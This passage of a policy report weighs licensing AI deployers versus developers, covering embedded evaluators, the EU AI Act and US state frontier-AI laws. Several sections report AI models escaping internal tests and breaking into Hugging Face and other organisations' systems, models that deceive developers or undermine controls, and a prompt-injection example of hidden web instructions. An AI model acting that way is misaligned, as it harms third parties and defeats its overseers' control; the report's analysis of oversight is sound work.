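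Banks have a similar problem with models they buy. The Federal Reserve guidance recognises that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but still recommends that the bank understand the product's design and check its results. A clinic with six nurses can't hire specialists to do this, as a bank with more than $30 billion in assets can, and licensing the clinic won't give its staff the skills.

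The clinic could still refuse to buy from a supplier that disclosed too little. A licence might require the clinic to use only assistants whose makers share test results, report known faults and announce changes to the model in advance. Thousands of clinics asking for the same documents would have more bargaining power than one. Such a requirement works best for ordinary medical errors, which a supplier can measure and describe, and would do little about a tendency in the model that the developer had failed to find.

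### Who would need a licence?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI. Roughly six million US businesses have employees, so licensing every deployer would mean about 1.5 million licences. Inspecting each holder once every three years would require 500,000 visits a year, or 5,000 inspectors making 100 visits each. Many of those visits would be to firms that use AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails.

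A better rule would require a licence only where a mistake could seriously hurt someone who can't judge the advice, and where the deployer's staffing or procedures affect the danger. That would cover the triage clinic but not a shop that uses AI to write product descriptions. Many of the businesses covered, such as hospitals and banks, already need permission to operate, so their regulators could add AI conditions to the existing licence. That would be cheaper than creating an AI agency that would have to learn about medicine and lending from scratch.

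Regulators might instead let software firms vet the businesses that buy their products. This vetting would need regular outside checks, since Massachusetts rejected many drivers whom ride-hailing companies had already approved.

Wherever the line goes, its wording matters. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. The bill defined "decision" as anything that could have such an effect, so these requirements, which may sound reasonable for a system that refuses loans, would also have covered many of the smaller choices leading up to a final decision.

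Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an employer that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement, so the employer might need to assess the algorithm, as well as any chatbot it used to draft the job description. They describe the employer as a small business, but the bill exempted companies that the government classed as small, so the paperwork would have fallen on larger ones. Their main point still holds. A company that has to write a report on every minor use of AI may write all of them badly, and bills with the same basic framework have appeared in at least a dozen states.

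A definition that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. New York City requires bias audits for hiring software, but only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Employers largely decide whether it does. When researchers checked 391 employers' websites in early 2024, they found only 18 audit reports. Some employers without reports may not have used such software, but an employer can also avoid the law by deciding that its managers still choose whom to hire.

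Lawmakers could avoid much of this by listing activities instead of defining decisions. English health law already does so for remote triage. The clinic doesn't have to work out whether its appointment reminders make a "consequential decision", because they aren't on the list. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, and new uses of AI will sometimes appear before the law covers them.

### Criminals and open-weight models

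A licence has little effect on someone who never intended to apply for one. A criminal can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. Chinese officials said in July 2026 that downloads of the country's open AI models had passed 10 billion worldwide, according to the *Cyber Industry Weekly* (2026), a bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity. This is not a count of users, since one person may download a model many times, but it is far too late to recall the copies.

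In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files from victims' computers. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. Licensing deployers would not have stopped the group. But the model did fairly routine work that a competent hacker could have done by hand, so the case is better evidence that licences would miss such users than that open models made the attack possible.

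However, the software reached Qwen over the internet through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rather than running it on the victim's machine. Supporters of regulating use can point out that many criminals depend on ordinary businesses in this way. Large models need expensive hardware, which most people rent. Sellers of illegal services need a way to collect money and an app store to carry their apps. A law could require these businesses to check who their larger customers are and cut off those who break the law.

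Payment companies have shown that this sort of pressure can work quickly. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing open-weight image models, banned models designed to imitate real people and said that payment companies had pressed it to act. Users had made many of these models for sexual images. But the news site 404 Media reported that by July users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

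Pressure on intermediaries therefore seems most useful against businesses that need a steady flow of customers, such as a website selling fake nude images. It is much weaker against a small group that pays with stolen cards or owns its hardware. It could also harm lawful users, since a payment company that fears a fine may drop a legitimate customer and offer no appeal. A cloud company usually can't tell from how much computing a customer rents whether that customer is running a clinic or a fraud.

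## Should the company that builds the model hold the licence?

The developer knows more about its model than a clinic or a cloud company does, so some people would license the developer. The case is strongest for dangers that arise inside the company, before anyone outside uses the model, and much weaker for models that are already public or cheap to reproduce.

### What the 2023 proposals would have licensed

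Most of the current debate goes back to four proposals from 2023. Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May, and Microsoft published *Governing AI* nine days later. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for a law.

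| Proposal | What would need a licence | What the holder would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Developing or releasing a model above a set level of capability | Meet safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and accept outside audits |
| Microsoft | Releasing a highly capable model, and running the data centres that host it | Give notice of large training runs, assess risks, test before release, secure the data centres |
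| Anderljung and colleagues | Releasing a frontier model, and possibly developing one | Assess risks, allow outside scrutiny, keep monitoring after release |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Developing an advanced general model such as GPT-4, or a model for a high-risk use such as facial recognition | Register information about models, manage risks, test before release, report incidents |

The senators' framework was the broadest, since a small company making facial recognition software might have needed a licence. Only Microsoft, which owned many data centres, proposed licensing them. Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside fines and other penalties. They considered licensing development as well as release because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before the public uses it.

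Altman's written testimony suggested "licensing or registration", and the senators also used both words. The difference matters because a company can register without anyone's approval.

None of the four became law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Hawley and Blumenthal returned that year with S. 2938, a bill to set up a federal testing programme. According to Congress Docket, the programme would include secret tests, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and, where feasible, independent assessments. Developers could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they complied, and the fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki.

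### The argument for regulating the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for regulating the developer as a company. They call this entity-based regulation, meaning rules that apply to a company because of what it is or does, regardless of any one model's properties. They have in mind the five to ten American companies that build the most powerful AI.

Their argument begins with dangers that no test of a model would reveal and no rule about models would cover. A rival government might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a developer's models under control. A company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such things.

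A developer can also use a powerful model without selling it, for example to trade on financial markets, and a law that required a certificate before sale would not apply. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer's best model can carry out long projects alone but knows little about biological weapons, while an older, weaker model knows a lot. Each might pass its own safety test, but the stronger model could get the missing knowledge from the weaker one.

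Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Once a drug company has shipped a batch of pills, it can do little to make those pills more dangerous. A bank, by contrast, keeps serving its customers, and one failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. For example, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

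Most AI services are like bank accounts, because the developer keeps running and updating them while criminals look for new ways to attack them. For example, someone might hide instructions on a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing a user's private information. Open-weight models are more like the pills, because once the developer has published the weights, supervising the company can't change the copies.

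Faults can also spread within a company. Developers use models to build other models and to watch for security breaches, so one untrustworthy model could corrupt its successors or hide a break-in. A regulator that looked at each model separately might miss these risks.

Regulating the company also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new tools. If the law requires a safety report for each new model, somebody has to decide which of these changes create one. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a change to a much older aircraft, which shows how such decisions can go wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and report especially risky decisions in between.

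Events in 2026 support the part of the argument about what happens before release. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems partly because of how Anthropic's outside partner had set up the tests, which no certificate for the finished model would have covered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about an incident involving Hugging Face that arose too early in development for a test of the final model to catch. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because its business is evaluating models and it wants more access to developers, but the timing of the incident supports the point.

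None of this strictly requires a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of rules without choosing among them. The lightest would make developers disclose how they train and test models. Stricter rules might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site, constant inspections and security clearances for staff. Like Bryant Walker Smith's argument about trustworthy robotaxi companies, the approach assumes that a regulator can judge a company's conduct more easily than its technology.

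### Counting operations or counting dollars

A law aimed at the largest developers has to define them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a rule covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

California's Senate Bill 1047 instead covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill did not require a licence, but the developer would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. California has since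 enacted a narrower law.

The number of operations was always a rough measure of danger, and it became less reliable in the month of the veto, when OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing on each question. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

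A Chinese model from December 2024, DeepSeek-V3, shows how far below the threshold a strong model could be. Engineers often estimate training operations like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use at each step × word fragments in the training data

DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about one-thirtieth of California's threshold. The company put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding its earlier research.

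Companies could also argue over what to count. For example, a training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, or one model may produce the data that trains another. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two states could answer such questions differently and that companies might design models to stay just under the threshold. Accountants would sometimes argue about research spending too, but they already do this sort of work.

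The two rules give different results for some companies. The table assumes, for illustration, that the price of computing halves every two years.

| Case | SB 1047 | The $1 billion rule |
|---|---|---|
| A company that spends $3 billion a year trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations for $300 million | Covers the model | Covers the company |
| The same company trains a small reasoning model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Does not cover this model | Covers the company's work on this model too |
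| A start-up that spends $150 million a year trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $110 million | Covers the model | Does not cover the start-up |
| Six years later, another start-up repeats that training run for $14 million | Does not cover the model | Does not cover the start-up |
| A software firm spends $50,000 adapting someone else's model for medical triage | Does not cover the adapted model | Does not cover the firm |

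The $100 million minimum would have kept SB 1047 from covering more and more ordinary companies as computing became cheaper. But it would also have exempted new models that were no safer than those already covered, just because training them had become cheaper. The spending rule has the same weakness, because it covers the leading companies as they move on to more powerful models, but not a small company that catches up with what the leaders could do a few years earlier.

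Licensing developers would also miss small firms that build on other companies' models. SB 1047 would have covered an adapted version of a covered model only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The triage firm would fall far below both thresholds. If the firm rents access to the model, a regulated developer can at least watch for misuse and cut off access, but it can do neither if the firm has downloaded an open-weight model.

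Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They say that regulating a few large companies would not be enough if models well behind the leaders became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They recommend heavy spending to make essential services harder to attack. They worry less about companies that split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, because courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and an AI company large enough to matter would find it hard to hide.

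A law could also combine the two rules by requiring any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations to meet standards across its whole business. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, appears to rely on the size of the company. According to BillTrack50, the bill provides for annual audits of developers with substantial revenue and AI spending, and continuing assessments of the largest developers by licensed outside bodies. A revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

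### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He cited as a precedent the federal examiners who work full-time inside the largest American banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12.

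Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment and desks.

Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes, but it can redact parts of it. On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed this and described some of what was missing, so readers know that evidence was removed but can't check the reasoning. Bank examiners also keep most of what they learn secret, but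 their agency can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR has no such power over Anthropic.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They may examine training, testing and internal use, but only within agreed limits, which Apollo can describe publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

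NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program looked much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the program as a useful step that OpenAI had taken voluntarily.

The lack of any legal obligation is also the main weakness. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had close friends at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges wrote a month before METR's team moved in, but the October agreement gave METR no legal powers.

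Anthropic has acknowledged some of these problems in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a separate agreement with the large consulting firm. The announcement said there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. This investment could solve the staffing problem, but it would make the evaluators' independence from the companies they assess even more important.

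### A charter to build advanced AI

A bill now before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), would give the government the access that evaluators currently have to negotiate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" would at first mean any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. DeepSeek-V3 would still have fallen below the bill's threshold.

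After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill therefore combines a licence for the company with approval of each product, much as aviation law does.

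The department would have complete access to a company's computer systems and buildings, including its data centres. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improved. The worst offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and employees could be barred from the industry for ten years.

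These powers would deal with the main weakness of the evaluators' position, but some of the definitions look hard to apply. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover models already on sale. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that rules triggered by dangerous traits give developers a reason not to look for those traits. The department's inspectors could look instead, but they would need to be as skilled as the developers' researchers.

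The requirement for anyone who "sells" advanced AI to hold a charter could also apply to far more than developers. The triage firm, which only adapts a model and sells the result to clinics, might need one. If so, the bill would close the gap for small firms but would require many more charters.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, and Wilkins reports growing support, but it isn't clear whether moderate Democrats will back the bill. President Trump, who could veto it, has resisted calls for more oversight.

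### Would a licence protect the biggest companies?

The cost of complying with a licence is easier for a large company to absorb. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Established developers might therefore support strict licensing to limit competition, just as taxi medallion owners opposed new taxis.

A high spending threshold largely answers this objection, because it exempts the small companies that the cost would hurt most. A regulator can also license every company that meets its standards. The risk is greater under H.R. 10538, which could cover companies with much smaller budgets. A long pause could also favour companies that already have advanced products, if they can keep selling them while newcomers wait.

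The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for more government oversight in 2026. They might have done so to shut out competitors, as this objection would predict, or because they were worried about the technology. Some employees of leading AI companies went further and endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop much of their employers' work. A wish to shut out competitors hardly explains that. Motives are a poor guide to whether a licence would harm competition, and the licence's cost to a newcomer is easier to measure.

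### Would the regulator be strong enough?

Banking, the model for much of this debate, gives reasons for doubt, because supervisors' access and legal powers did not help much when officials were slow to use them. About 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase when it made large trading losses in 2012. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

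An AI regulator might also struggle to hire experts, but it would supervise only a few companies, so a fairly small expert staff could be enough. Evidence from 2026 supports the worry about weak supervision. The people with the best access to Anthropic and OpenAI have no power over either company, and the companies decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

After an accident, a licensed developer might also try to avoid blame by pointing out that the government had inspected its procedures and allowed it to continue, much as Uber's lawyers pointed to a driver's background checks. Legislators can limit this defence by specifying that a licence is not proof of reasonable care, as California has done for AI audits. Anthropic similarly says that its evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for its models. Nobody yet knows whether courts would treat a licence the same way, because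 no American AI developer holds one of this kind.

### Is licensing developers feasible at all?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that governments could not restrict powerful AI to a few licence holders. Training costs would fall, models would leak or developers would publish them, and keeping powerful AI from everyone else would require very intrusive controls on computing in every country. They also thought licensing would make AI less safe by concentrating it. If thousands of products relied on the same two or three models, a single flaw could affect all of them, and fewer outsiders could study the models. They preferred to strengthen defences against misuse, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

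The objection that licensing developers would not contain the technology was largely correct. DeepSeek-V3 cost a small fraction of what the models SB 1047 was written to cover were expected to cost, and Chinese open models have already spread widely. An American licence would do little to stop developers abroad from making more.

Their claim about concentration is less convincing, because the most advanced AI is already concentrated in a few companies without any licence. Building it can cost billions of dollars, which keeps most competitors out. Concentration also makes supervision easier. A regulator could inspect five to ten American developers even if it couldn't control every copy of an older model. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such inspections are practical, at least at a company that has agreed to them.

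## Where do AI laws now place the duty?

Most AI laws place the main duty of safety on the company that develops a model or builds a product on it. Businesses that use the product have lighter duties and rarely have to prove they are competent before using it. The European Union has divided the duties in the most detail, though the largest part of its law does not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

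The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the pattern of older EU laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. It places most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever puts a model or system on the market under their own name.

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others are on a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

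Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the listed uses, the provider certifies its own system. A medical device goes through the existing device procedure, which often involves an outside body. The provider must also run a quality management system and keep monitoring the product after sale, so the Act regulates the company to some extent as well as the product.

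A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and have trained people with real authority oversee the system. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on people's rights before first use. But a deployer does not need approval to start. A clinic, for example, would have to have a competent nurse oversee its triage assistant, but no inspector would check this before the first patient used it.

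The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended earlier law to lighten one of the deployer's duties. Deployers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support staff in learning about it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The recitals explain that the old duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies.

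The same regulation banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system that is meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

### When the clinic becomes the provider

Suppose the triage clinic is in Ireland rather than England, so the Act applies. Normally the software firm is the provider of the triage assistant and the clinic is the deployer. The developer is the provider of the underlying general model and has separate duties. But a company can become a provider by what it does with somebody else's system.

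| What happens | Provider of the triage system |
|---|---|
| The clinic uses the assistant as the firm sold it | The software firm |
| The clinic puts its own name on the assistant | The clinic, though a contract can divide the work differently |
| The clinic makes a substantial change that the firm's assessment did not foresee | The clinic |
| The clinic sets up a general office chatbot to triage emergencies | The clinic |

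The easiest way for a deployer to take on a manufacturer's duties by accident is to change an AI system's purpose. If a manager at a clinic instructs a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, the clinic could take on those duties even if nobody changes the code.

Under the amending regulation, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must give the new provider technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing where relevant. It has none of these duties if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid them with a line in its terms. A clinic that missed that line and turned the chatbot into a high-risk system would have all of a provider's obligations but little of the information needed to meet them.

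The software firm is better placed because it must have a written agreement with the developer covering the information and technical access it needs. Since the amendment, a company that breaks this rule can be fined.

If the firm trains the developer's model further, it may become the provider of a *model* too. Under guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in 2025, this generally happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $300 million to train:

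(3 × 10²⁶) ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ operations, or about $100 million at the same price

A firm that spent $50,000 adapting the model would fall short by a factor of 2,000. It would be responsible for the triage system, and the developer would remain responsible for the model.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

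Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can add models below that threshold. The provider must notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold, but does not need permission to release it.

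### Later deadlines

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on sexual images without consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

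The EU put off the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies that would assess products. A triage assistant that counts as a medical device may not have to comply until August 2028.

Systems already on sale when the rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. This gives the software firm a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the assistant safer. It also means nobody has yet tested the Act's central idea, conformity assessment for high-risk AI.

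### The Commission's new powers

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. Its AI Office does this work, and the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

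The amending regulation also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties. National authorities will supervise deployers like the clinic.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them, but gives the date as September 1.

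### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies. A Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

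It is less clear whether it could do so here. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this puts the incidents beyond the Act's reach. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

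The European Commission says duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes this position and also cites the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori calls the EU AI Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

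The Commission probably has the better case when the escaped model is a version of one already on sale, since its provider then has a continuing duty to assess the risks. The case is harder for a model the company never released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš argues that models a company uses only in-house may still fall under the Act. One of its recitals exempts purely internal uses only if they do not affect people's rights, and a company whose model has broken into someone else's systems may struggle to meet that condition.

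The duty to report incidents raises similar questions. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. OpenAI did not report an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. Soares writes that the Commission considers OpenAI to have been required to report it.

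Even a clear power to recall a model might not prevent the next incident. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that a company could say it had shut down that model and moved to another. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the whole company partly because of this kind of problem.

So far the Commission has fined neither company over the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

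### Three American states and the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. These laws do not regulate businesses that only use those models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
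| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| What to publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| When to report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Reporting required |
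| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Similar enforcement |

New York's law began as a stricter bill, and amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought it close to California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws still differ because New York's regulators can write detailed rules, while California relies on its legislature to update definitions. Illinois went furthest by adding the audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that the thresholds may cover only a few companies for now.

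California lets each large developer write its own safety framework and makes it illegal for the developer to violate that framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. This approach holds developers to their own commitments, so a developer can limit its duty by committing to less.

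The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing technical standards into statute, but a weaker one for the narrow definition of a reportable incident.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed that weakness. SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but not during an evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August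 that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted it tougher. If California widened the definition of a critical safety incident, regulators would hear about dangerous failures before anyone was hurt, much as aviation regulators collect reports of near misses.

### Colorado's duties for deployers

Colorado's 2024 law addressed decisions about people rather than catastrophic risks. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell people when AI was involved, and let them appeal.

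The law never took effect in that form. Legislators moved its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, after businesses complained about the cost. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Developers must give deployers documentation about their systems. Deployers must disclose their use of automated technology, explain decisions that go against people, and let them correct wrong data and have a human review the result.

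The deployer therefore still answers to the person affected, which makes sense because that person may never have heard of the developer. But these duties mostly require the deployer to explain a decision after the fact. They would help a patient whom the system wrongly refused an appointment, but would do much less for one who stayed at home because of its bad advice.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use it to offer products or services. It calls both "AI business operators", and both can have duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. The duties include managing risks, explaining results where technically possible, protecting users, arranging human oversight and keeping records.

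The duties overlap, but the government's detailed rules avoid some duplication. A company that offers a developer's AI without significantly changing it doesn't have to repeat the required safety measures if the developer has already taken them. A clinic that offered the triage assistant to patients might benefit from this exemption. The same exemption would be a poor rule for staffing, because the developer can't supply the nurse.

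Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations may also have to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a large developer. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is no evidence yet on whether its penalties change behaviour.

### Proposals in Washington

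The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI even as the states' laws have become more alike, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would replace state AI laws with a federal law.

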